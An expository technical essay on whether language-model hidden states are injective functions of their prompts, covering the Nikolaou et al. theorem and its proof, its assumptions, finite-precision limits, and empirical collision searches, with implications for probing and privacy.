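# Do the Internal States of Language Models Preserve Their Inputs, and What Follows for Probing and Transparency?

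## What does it mean for a language model to preserve its input?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. The model converts the user's text, called the prompt, into lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and turns the result back into text only at the end. Researchers call the intermediate lists hidden states. In much of the work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), researchers read properties off these states or change them to see the effect.

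If a language model's hidden states still contain everything that was in the prompt, a company that stores them is storing its users' text in another form, and a researcher who cannot find some property of the prompt in them cannot blame missing information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, although many in the field had assumed that hidden states lose some of the prompt. What this result implies about preservation depends on which hidden states we consider and what we mean by "preserve".

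### From three tokens to a prediction

A tokeniser cuts the prompt "The cat sat" into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is one token. Mistral-7B, one of the models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The model's embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each entry, and the rows for "The", "cat" and "sat" are the vectors the computation starts with. Their length, meaning the count of numbers in each vector, stays the same throughout. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

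*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer updates the vectors by addition. For every position, an attention step computes weights that sum to one, forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from several positions, and adds the result to the vector already there. At "sat", the weights might be 0.1 for "The", 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "sat". A real layer has several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, and the layer adds that output as well. The model normalises the vectors before both the attention and feed-forward steps to keep their size within bounds. A signal that depends on position supplies information about word order.

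The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers with causal attention, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "The" therefore depends only on "The", the state at "cat" depends on "The cat", and the state at "sat" depends on the whole prompt. In a model of Gaperon's size, these three tokens produce 96 hidden states, which together contain nearly 400,000 numbers.

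To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's state at "sat" by a second matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for "on" and 0.2 for "down", with the rest spread over the other tokens. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the procedure.

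### Injective maps, images and collisions

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Whether it is injective depends on which inputs are allowed. Squaring is not injective on all numbers, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective on positive numbers. Similarly, many components of a transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), and an equal-weight average gives 3 for both (2, 4) and (1, 5). But a transformer's inputs are prompts, and with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length there are only finitely many of those. The whole map from prompts to states can be injective even though its parts are not injective on arbitrary vectors.

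The image of a function is the set of outputs that its inputs produce. If the function doubles whole numbers, its image is the even numbers, and 7 lies outside it. A transformer's image is a finite set of points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Steering means altering hidden states directly, typically by adding a fixed vector, to change a model's behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that the steered states almost surely lie outside the image, meaning that no prompt could have produced them. An injective map can leave most of the space empty, because injectivity only requires that different prompts produce different points.

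A collision occurs when two different prompts produce the same internal state. Nikolaou and colleagues describe how to construct one by giving two vocabulary entries exactly the same embedding. If "cat" and "dog" share an embedding, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" produce the same numbers at every layer, and no method can tell from those numbers which prompt was the input. In a near collision, two states differ by less than a stated tolerance. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) looks for both kinds among vectors computed from DNA sequences. It notes that an exact collision rules out unique recovery of the sequences concerned, whereas a near collision may only make recovery less stable. Finding no collisions in a finite sample does not establish injectivity.

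### The last-token state, the state matrix and the output text

A model's "representation" or "output" can refer to any of three objects, so it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The last-token state is the vector at the final position, "sat" in the example. The claim that this vector identifies the prompt is strong, because it means every possible prompt produces a different vector. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion prompts of three tokens alone, and the vector has 4,096 numbers whether the prompt is three tokens long or three thousand. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their theorem for this state because it alone determines the next token.

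The state matrix collects the hidden states of all positions at one layer, with one row per token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) define it this way in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* and point out that row *t* depends only on the first *t* tokens. One can therefore identify the input one row at a time. Someone who has already worked out "The cat" needs the third row only to choose among 32,000 candidates for the next token, so identifying three tokens takes at most 96,000 comparisons. The last-token state, by contrast, must distinguish all 33 trillion possible three-token prompts at once.

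The two claims already differ before the first layer runs. Anyone who has the embedding matrix can read the prompt from its three embeddings, but the vector at the last position contains only "sat" and its place in the sequence, so it is the same for "The cat sat" and "The dog sat". Only attention can bring the earlier words into that vector. The final last-token state can be computed from the state matrix at any layer, so if different prompts always have different final last-token states, they must also have different state matrices at every layer. But different matrices can still have the same last row. A paper that reports recovering prompts from "hidden states" may therefore be using the whole matrix rather than the last vector, as Słowikowski and Majewski do, and as the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues does.

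The map from prompts to output text is not injective, since many different prompts that end in "answer with yes or no" receive the answer "yes". According to a blog commentary that shares the paper's title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of users on X posted ChatGPT screenshots "disproving" the theorem, mostly for this kind of reason. Such examples do not refute the theorem, because the paper does not claim that the map to text is injective.

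The next-token distribution comes between the last-token state and the text, and like the state, it preserves the input. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to the distribution: under the same assumptions, different prompts almost surely give different lists of probabilities. For example, the probability of "yes" may be 0.91 after one prompt and 0.92 after another. The model will usually print "yes" in both cases, and the difference is lost only when the program picks a single token.

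### Three senses of "preserved"

Even for a fixed object, such as the last-token state, saying that it preserves the prompt can mean at least three things: that no two prompts produce the same state, that the prompt can be recovered from the state despite a given amount of noise, or that a given reader can extract a given property. A toy model with four prompts and a single number as its hidden state is enough to show how these differ.

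| Prompt | Hidden state | Language | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cat sleeps" | 0 | English | animal |
| "Le chat dort" | 0.01 | French | animal |
| "The soup boils" | 1 | English | food |
| "La soupe bout" | 1.01 | French | food |

No two prompts share a number, so the map is injective and, with exact numbers, the state identifies the prompt.

Injectivity does not guarantee that an observer can recover the input from a noisy state. The separation margin, the smallest distance between any two states, is 0.01 in this example. An observer who picks the nearest of the four points is certain to be right only while the error stays below half of that, 0.005. Nikolaou and colleagues give a condition of the same form for their algorithm, which tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates for the next token. With an error of 0.02 added to the state for "The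 cat sleeps", the nearest point becomes "Le chat dort". Rounding to one decimal place turns both animal prompts into 0.0 and both food prompts into 1.0, so a map that was injective before rounding now has two collisions.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer's last-token states for two different sequences can become arbitrarily close. The sequences are identical except that one repeats the final token once more. Their last-token states converge as the sequences grow longer, provided that the influence of positional information fades with distance. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the difference eventually becomes too small to represent, and the model can no longer respond to the two sequences differently.

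A given reader can fail to extract information from a state even when there is no noise. Suppose the reader is a rule with a single cut-off that gives one answer below it and the other above it. This rule separates animals from food perfectly, but it cannot fully separate English from French, because the two languages alternate along the line. The best single cut-off classifies three of the four prompts correctly, while a rule with three cut-offs would classify all four correctly from the same states.

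Mutual information measures how much information a state X contains about a property Y, regardless of the reader. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If the four prompts are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about the language, and knowing the exact state removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information between the state and the subject is also one bit. The state therefore contains the same amount of information about both properties, though one is far easier to extract.

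Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure that captures the difference. Usable information is the amount by which a limited class of predictors can reduce uncertainty. For single cut-off rules, with a probability attached to each side of the cut, it is one bit for subject and about 0.31 bits for language. They give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the message may contain all of the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message increases usable information without adding mutual information.

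These senses cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. If we move the four states to 0, 1, 2 and 3, we can recover the prompt despite errors of almost 0.5, but a single cut-off still cannot identify its language. If we instead leave the states in their original positions and add errors of 0.1, we can no longer recover the prompt reliably, but we can still identify its subject without error.

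In practice the reader is usually a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a probe that separates positive from negative sentences. A linear probe with two answers projects each state onto one direction and applies a cut-off, the same rule as in the toy model. The reader can also be much larger. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) calls a model invertible for his purposes only if one can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, which he sets at around 24 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work. He trained a decoder to regenerate inputs of up to 512 tokens from the last-token state of a small transformer that had learned next-token prediction. The decoder got about 5% of the tokens right, hardly more than with an untrained transformer.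 Badger also holds that, on any ordinary finite dataset, distinct inputs almost certainly give distinct outputs. Both can be true, because the 5% measures what one decoder could extract with a limited amount of computation, and the state could still identify the prompt exactly.

A probe of any size shows what information an outside observer can extract. To test whether the model itself relies on that information, researchers use interventions, in which they change a hidden state or another internal value during a run and observe the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". In the toy model, one would replace 0 with 0.01 and see whether the continuation switches from English to French. If it does not, the state still contains the language of the prompt, but this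 change to it has no effect on what the model writes.

### Lossy or lossless

One view is that transformers lose information because normalisation and activation functions map many vectors to one, attention mixes many positions into one vector, and the last position has to absorb an ever longer text. Barbero and colleagues proved a theorem supporting this view, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) restates it, describing a last-token state that is increasingly overwhelmed as the sequence grows. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the relevant function is the map from prompts to states, and that this map is almost surely lossless, whatever the transformer's components do to arbitrary vectors. The two theorems are compatible, since states can come arbitrarily close without ever being equal, and much of the disagreement is over what "preserve" should mean. The rest is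 about how far apart actual models keep the states of different prompts at finite numerical precision, and what anyone can do with the differences that remain.

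## Why do different prompts almost surely get different internal states?

The view that transformers lose information is based on their components. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the mean and nearly all information about scale. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) therefore give almost the same output. The outputs differ slightly because models add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With ε at 0.00001, corresponding entries differ by less than 0.00001.

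Activation functions, the non-linear steps inside the feed-forward networks, are also many-to-one. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. For negative inputs, GELU, a smooth alternative, dips below zero and rises back towards it, so inputs of about −0.5 and −1.05 both give −0.154. Residual terms can also cancel. If a layer's output is the exact negative of the vector it is added to, the sum is zero whatever that vector was.

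In *Attention is not all you need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that a stack made only of attention layers loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues cite the paper as part of the case that transformers lose information about their inputs. The rank of a state matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, and at rank one every row is a multiple of a single vector. As an example of doubly exponential decay, a quantity that is squared at each layer falls from 0.1 to 0.00000001 in three layers. But the theorem leaves out the residual connections and feed-forward networks that transformers also have. Rank also describes the positions within one prompt, so all the rows could be identical within each of two prompts and still differ between them.

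Even so, the whole model may merge no prompts. A component merges two prompts only if it gives the same output for the vectors that reach it from each. Layer normalisation does this exactly only when the two vectors differ by the same amount in every coordinate, which for vectors of 4,096 numbers requires 4,095 equalities to hold at once. This might happen for many prompts, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, the number of possible prompts has about 4,500 digits. But that number is finite, whereas the model's parameters can vary continuously, and the proof relies on this difference.

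### What the theorem covers

Nikolaou and colleagues released their proof in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They consider a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, meaning its weights, biases and embeddings, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token state after the final layer for a prompt s. The starting parameters come from a probability distribution with a density, which spreads probability over volumes and puts none on single points, lines or surfaces. Training then takes any finite number T of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained parameters θ_T satisfy

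s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all pairs of prompts at once.

"Almost surely" means with probability one, and the probability here is over the random starting parameters, not the prompts. A given trained model either has a collision or does not. By the theorem, the probability of starting from parameters that lead to a collision is zero. Such parameters do exist, just as a line on a dartboard exists even though a point chosen at random on the board has probability zero of lying exactly on it.

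### A model with one parameter

A toy model shows why exceptions can exist and still have probability zero. It represents "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 2, and every prompt has two tokens. The last-token state is the second token's number plus *w* times the first token's number, where *w* stands in for attention.

| Prompt | State | At *w* = 0.5 | At *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat cat" | 1 + *w* | 1.5 | 2 |
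| "cat dog" | 2 + *w* | 2.5 | 3 |
| "dog cat" | 1 + 2*w* | 2 | 3 |
| "dog dog" | 2 + 2*w* | 3 | 4 |

At *w* = 1, "cat dog" and "dog cat" get the same state. Setting each pair of states equal in turn shows that such collisions occur only at *w* = −1, 0 and 1. If *w* is drawn from a bell curve, the probability that it exactly equals any of these values is zero.

Now suppose the model squares its state at the end. Squaring is many-to-one, so two prompts also collide when their sums are opposite numbers. This adds −3/2, −4/3, −3/4 and −2/3 to the list of bad values, which grows from three to seven. The probability of drawing one of them is still zero.

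With ReLU instead of squaring, "cat cat", "dog cat" and "dog dog" all get the state 0 whenever *w* is −1 or less. If *w* is drawn from a standard bell curve, this happens about 16% of the time. Both functions are many-to-one, but only ReLU is flat over an interval, which covers half the number line.

### From one pair of prompts to all pairs

Real-analytic functions are the general class that has no such flat stretches. Near every point, a real-analytic function equals a convergent power series, as the exponential eˣ equals 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ⋯. The function's values on any small region determine its values everywhere else, so if it is zero on one region, it is zero everywhere.

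Nikolaou and colleagues check that each part of the transformer is real-analytic in the parameters. Matrix products are polynomials, and attention weights are exponentials divided by a positive sum. In layer normalisation, ε keeps the expression under the square root above zero. The proof has to rewrite the causal attention mask, which programmers usually implement by adding minus infinity to some scores. It multiplies the exponentials by ones and zeros instead and then rescales each row. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero, so the last-token state is real-analytic in the parameters.

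Take the prompts s = "The cat sat" and s′ = "The dog sat", and let h be the squared distance between their last-token states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in a plane. In the toy model without squaring, h for "cat dog" and "dog cat" is (1 − *w*)², which is zero only at *w* = 1.

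To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last-token states. This setting does not have to resemble a trained model. If the prompts differ in their final token or their length, the proof sets all the layers' parameters to zero. The residual connections then pass the input through unchanged, so the last-token state is the final token's embedding plus a vector for its position. It is easy to choose embeddings and position vectors that make this sum different for the two prompts.

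"The cat sat" and "The dog sat" have the same length and final token, so the proof has to carry the difference forward with one attention head in the first layer:

- "cat" and "sat" receive an embedding e, and all other tokens, including "dog", receive zero. Position 2 receives a vector p and position 3 a vector q. The three vectors are perpendicular, and the entries of each sum to zero so that normalisation only rescales them. This requires at least four dimensions.
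- The head computes its scores so that, at "sat", only position 2 has a non-zero score. Making that score large puts almost all the attention weight on position 2.
- The head copies forward the e component of what it finds there, which is present for "cat" and absent for "dog". The output at "sat" therefore differs, and the remaining layers, with all their parameters at zero, leave the difference intact.

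The published construction does not separate "The cat sat" from "The sat sat", because it gives the same embedding to the first prompt's distinguishing token and to the shared final token. Swapping the roles of the two prompts closes this small gap.

For each pair of different prompts, the parameters that give both prompts the same internal state form a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and parameters drawn from a distribution with a density almost surely fall outside it.

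A union of countably many sets of measure zero also has measure zero, so this step would work even without a maximum length. But the maximum length also guarantees a positive separation margin, because the smallest of finitely many positive distances is positive. With prompts of unlimited length, every distance could be positive while some pairs got arbitrarily close, as the growing sequences of Barbero and colleagues do.

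### Why a training step does not create collisions

Training moves the parameters in a particular direction, so it might move them into the bad set. A gradient-descent step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. In the toy model, suppose the loss is *w*²/2, whose gradient is *w*. With η = 1, one step sends every starting value to 0, where "cat cat" and "dog cat" collide. With η = 0.5, the step halves *w*, so in the model without squaring, only the starting values −2, 0 and 2 land on a bad value.

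In many dimensions, the determinant of the step's Jacobian matrix measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near a point. For gradient descent this matrix is I − η∇²L, where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its determinant is again a real-analytic function of θ, so one non-zero value is enough to show that it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all parameters at zero and find

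(1 − η²‖u‖²)^d

where d is the length of the state vectors, and u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the target distribution for the next token. When there is one correct token out of n, the length of u is √(1 − 1/n), just under 1, and no other target makes it longer. Any η between 0 and 1 therefore gives a positive result. This explains the condition on step sizes, which is stricter than it needs to be, since a larger η makes the expression zero only if it equals 1/‖u‖ exactly.

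The step is locally reversible wherever the determinant is not zero. Countably many small regions on which the step is reversible cover all of these points, so only a set of measure zero can land in a set of measure zero. The parameters therefore still have a density after one step, and the same argument applies to the next step. It also applies to batches of training examples, because averaging over a batch only replaces u with an average whose length is at most 1.

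The guarantee applies after any finite number of steps, but not in the limit. With η = 0.5, the toy parameter halves at every step, so it approaches 0 but never reaches it. If it starts at 0.5, the states of "cat cat" and "dog cat" are less than 0.0000005 apart after 20 steps. The distance between them stays positive after every step, as the theorem guarantees, but it tends to zero.

### Which models and training methods meet the assumptions

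| Assumption in the proof | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Finite vocabulary and maximum length | Met |
| At least four dimensions and one attention head per layer | Met |
| Real-analytic activation functions | Met by most current models with public weights, not by ReLU models |
| The same feed-forward network for every token in a layer | Not met by models with expert routing |
| A learned vector for each position | Met by GPT-2, not by models with rotary positions |
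| Starting parameters with a density | Met for most weights, often not for biases and normalisation |
| Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, step size between 0 and 1 | Step sizes usually met, the method itself usually not |
| Real-number arithmetic | Never met |

Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed the activation functions of 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use GELU, the similar function SiLU, or versions of these with an extra multiplication. These functions are all real-analytic. The proof doesn't cover older models that use ReLU, because ReLU is not real-analytic.

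ReLU models may still avoid collisions, because the residual connection helps. If the toy model adds ReLU(z) to its state z instead of replacing z with it, the result always increases with z, and the only bad values are again −1, 0 and 1. The same reasoning should extend to full transformers. For any two prompts, every ReLU unit is either on or off at each position, so there are finitely many patterns. With the pattern held fixed, the network is a real-analytic formula. The hand-built settings from the proof switch off the feed-forward networks, so they separate the prompts under every pattern. All the collisions therefore lie in a finite union of sets of measure zero. This argument covers untrained models, and the training step would need the same treatment.

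In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. A slight change in the parameters can switch a token from one network to another, so the state can jump. The survey includes Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which work this way, but covers only their activation functions. A given prompt can be routed in only finitely many ways, so the pattern-by-pattern argument for ReLU should also work here, but the published proof does not include it.

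The proof also assumes that each position has a learned vector, as in GPT-2. This assumption matters more, because the theorem can fail without it. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects only the attention weights.

Suppose such a model receives the prompts "no" and "no no", with nothing before them. Every position starts with the same vector. Attention weights sum to one, so any weighted average of these identical vectors is that same vector. Every position therefore gets the same update in the first layer and, by the same reasoning, in every later layer. The two prompts then have identical last-token states for every setting of the parameters, so the proof's h is zero everywhere and no hand-built setting can separate them.

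A special token at the start of the text removes this collision, because the share of attention that token receives can depend on how many times "no" occurs. The tokenisers of Llama and Mistral add such a token by default. With this token, there is probably a parameter setting for every pair of prompts that gives them different internal states, but the published construction does not provide one because it relies on learned position vectors.

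Developers commonly initialise biases at exactly 0 and normalisation scales at exactly 1, which means the starting distribution has no density over the full set of parameters. The hand-built settings can use the same fixed values, so the result for untrained models still holds. But the argument about training does not apply as written, because it assumes a density before the first training step.

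Developers usually train large models with Adam or a related optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. They also clip gradients, shrinking any whose length exceeds a limit. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, replace the cross-entropy loss. Each of these changes alters the map from old parameters to new ones, and the published determinant calculation covers none of them. Probably none of them collapses volumes as the toy step with η = 1 does, but proving this requires a separate calculation.

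**Low-precision training.** Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase with flat steps, which a non-constant real-analytic function cannot have. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to training in 32, 16 or 8 bits, although the rounding is coarser at 16 and 8.

### Collisions made by hand

Nikolaou and colleagues also describe how someone could deliberately build a model with collisions. One way is to give two tokens the same embedding. Another is to give two positions the same position vector and tune the remaining weights to suppress every other sign of position. The tuning is necessary because the causal mask also carries information about order. Prompts that differ only at those two positions can then collide. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation and non-smooth activation functions as other ways to cause collisions.

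They regard these cases as deliberate engineering that random initialisation and standard training would never produce. This is right for parameters that start at random, but developers also set some parameters by rule, which can cause collisions unintentionally. If a developer adds two new tokens to a trained model and gives both the average of the existing embeddings, prompts that differ only in those tokens get the same internal states until further training separates them.

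### From hidden states to output probabilities

Different last-token states do not automatically give different next-token probabilities, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The extension in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* therefore needs a further step, but the same method of proof works. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so if the lists differ for at least one setting of the parameters, they are identical only on a set of settings with measure zero.

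The paper uses the extension to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that does not visibly contain it. In a typical experiment, researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's text) to instruct a teacher model to love cats, and the teacher then generates sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers can come to prefer cats too. The theoretical question is whether the teacher's responses identify its system prompt.

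Suppose one tries out a candidate system prompt s and measures how poorly it predicts the responses that the teacher gave under its true prompt s*. The measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those responses, and it splits into two terms:

loss(s) = entropy of the responses under s* + KL divergence between the responses under s* and under s

The first term does not depend on s. The second measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The true prompt therefore always achieves the lowest possible loss. The extended theorem shows that no other prompt produces the same probabilities, so only the true prompt achieves this minimum.

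The result assumes that the response probabilities are fully known, but real datasets contain a limited number of samples, often filtered. The best prompt is also hard to find. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and datasets of 10,000 responses, the paper's search method found prompts that named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. Their average loss was 0.437, compared with 0.410 for the true prompts and 0.523 with no system prompt. The search recovered the gist of the instruction but did not reach the theory's optimum.

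### What "almost surely" means for a stored model

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the separation margin between states is positive, but they give no lower bound for it. With *w* = 1.000001, the toy states of "cat dog" and "dog cat" differ by only 0.000001, which satisfies the theorem just as a difference of 100 would. They also cite older theorems showing that a transformer of suitable size can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Such a function might ignore most of its input and give thousands of prompts the same output. A model that stays within 0.001 of that function could give every prompt a different state and still place those thousands of prompts within 0.002 of one another.

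The theorem also holds before training. In exact arithmetic, a network with random weights that produces gibberish almost surely gives different prompts different internal states, as a capable model does. Injectivity therefore doesn't come from training, and it cannot explain why a trained model is good at anything. Sutter and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result for untrained networks, though only for the whole state matrix.

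A more basic objection is that a statement that holds except on a set of measure zero could logically still fail for every model anyone has ever run. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and 16 bits allow at most 65,536 values. The settings a computer can store therefore form a finite set, which has measure zero just as the collision set does. Similarly, a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, yet every number a computer stores in floating-point form is rational.

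The theorem can reasonably be defended as an idealisation, like much applied mathematics, but then the case for any particular model depends on experiments that check whether it behaves as the theorem describes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran such experiments and found no collisions in billions of comparisons. They also claim that neither initialisation nor training "will ever place a model inside that set", which the proof does not establish for stored models.

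The proof shows that, in the architecture it covers, no pair of prompts collides for every choice of parameters. No finite number of comparisons could show this. Such pairs do exist in some models outside the proof. In a rotary model without a start token, "no" and "no no" always collide, and neither training nor extra precision would separate them. Where the proof applies, a collision in a real model must come from rounding or from special parameter values. How often rounding causes one depends on how far apart the states are.

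## Do real models, with finite precision, keep every prompt apart?

A computer stores each number in a hidden state with a fixed number of bits, so the state can take only finitely many values. At 16 bits per number, a common precision for running large models, a state of 4,096 numbers occupies 65,536 bits and can take at most 2^65,536 values. Many current models accept prompts long enough for the number of possible prompts to exceed this limit.

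### When prompts outnumber states

Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with public weights, has states of this size and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Choosing one token from that vocabulary takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the resulting limit on the number of tokens L that one vector can determine:

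L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

where d is the length of the vector, b the number of bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 3,862 tokens.

| Bits per entry | Bits per state | Longest prompt before collisions are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 3,862 tokens |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,931 tokens |
| 4 | 16,384 | 965 tokens |

At 3,862 tokens and 16 bits, there are about eight storable states for every prompt. At 3,863 tokens, there are about 16,000 prompts for every storable state, so some prompts must share a last-token state. (The exact limit is slightly lower because some 16-bit patterns represent infinity or an error instead of a number.) Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so over its full range of inputs, the map from prompts to 16-bit last-token states cannot be injective. This limit doesn't apply to the theorem because it uses real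 numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

This argument does not identify any colliding pair. It also does not imply that collisions are common among the prompts people write, because almost all prompts of 3,863 tokens are random strings. If rounding scattered the states evenly over all storable values, a collision would become likely only after about 2^32,768 prompts, far more than anyone could run. Collisions in practice therefore depend on whether a model places the states of some prompts unusually close together.

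A state matrix has enough bits to distinguish every prompt, however long, because each additional token takes about 17 bits to specify and adds a row of 65,536 bits. Rounding could still make the matrices for two prompts identical, but only if it made their rows identical at the first position where the prompts differ, where the same prefix is followed by two different tokens.

Ordinary text reaches the limit later than random text, because earlier words make later ones partly predictable. Compression figures from Kuratov and colleagues give a rough estimate of the limit for ordinary text. Their 1,568-token passages, stored as plain text, take up about 0.8 times as many bits as the 65,536-bit vector, or 33 bits per token. Compressing book text with the predictions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shrinks it by a factor of 6.77, to about 5 bits per token. At that rate, the vector has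 enough bits for about 13,000 tokens. A better predictor would need fewer bits per token, which would raise the limit.

### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much of this capacity a model can use. They put one trainable vector in front of the model's input, where a token's embedding would go, and left the model unchanged. They then used gradient descent to adjust the vector for up to 5,000 steps so that the model would predict each token of a chosen text. They defined capacity as the length of the longest text for which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

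For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of random words. For Pythia-160M, whose vectors have only 768 numbers, one vector could hold 80 tokens from a book. Llama's vector could hold more of a book because the model can predict much of the text without it. The two Llama results are close when measured in bits, since the vector removed 4,866 bits of uncertainty about the books and 4,541 about the random words. Capacity therefore seems to be a fixed number of bits, which supports the estimate for ordinary text above. But that capacity is only about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector occupies.

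These vectors came from a search, whereas a hidden state comes from running the model on a text. Searches from different starting points led to very different vectors for the same text, and blends of two such vectors reproduced it with errors. So the experiment shows that a vector of this size can hold 1,568 tokens in a form the model can read, but not that the last-token state holds a long prompt in such a form. Badger's decoder, which worked from ordinary last-token states, recovered only about 5% of the tokens.

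### The search for collisions in natural text

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection called The Pile, and Python code on GitHub. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The table lists the smallest distance between any two states in four of the models.

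| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The experiments use two definitions of a practical collision. The first is a Euclidean distance below 0.000001. The second is a standard test in the programming library PyTorch, which requires every pair of corresponding entries to agree to within about one part in 100,000, plus an absolute allowance of 0.00000001. Neither definition implies the other. Two vectors with 4,096 entries near 1 can pass the PyTorch test at a distance of 0.0006. Two vectors that differ only by 0.0000005 in a single entry, which is zero in one of them, meet the distance threshold but fail the PyTorch test. No pair in the experiments met either definition.

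The distances are better evidence than the absence of collisions. Even if the 5 billion pairs were independent, a collision rate of about 1 in 1.7 billion would be compatible with finding none. A service that handles 100 million prompts creates 5 million billion pairs, so that rate would produce about 3 million collisions. But if collisions were nearly that common, some of the sampled pairs should have come close to colliding. In the last layer, the smallest distance between any pair was more than 600,000 times the threshold.

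In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the closest pairs were Python snippets that differed only by one or more newlines at the end. Their last-layer distances were 1.274 and 1.146, respectively. The Llama figure conflicts with the 0.620 in the table above, which is from the same paper, but both are far above the threshold. Nikolaou and colleagues found no pair of clearly different prompts that were similarly close.

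### What the "exhaustive" test covers

In a harder test for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts whose last-token states were closest together and appended every vocabulary token to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they report no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B.

The two prompts in each pair almost certainly shared a prefix and differed only in the final token. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so the continuations of a single prefix form about 34 billion pairs, a number the paper gives for single-token prompts. Ten prefixes taken separately give about 343 billion pairs, which matches the reported figure. Comparing all 2.6 million extended prompts with one another would have given about 3.4 trillion. The figure cannot be right for GPT-2 Small, whose 50,257 tokens give about 12.6 billion pairs by the same method.

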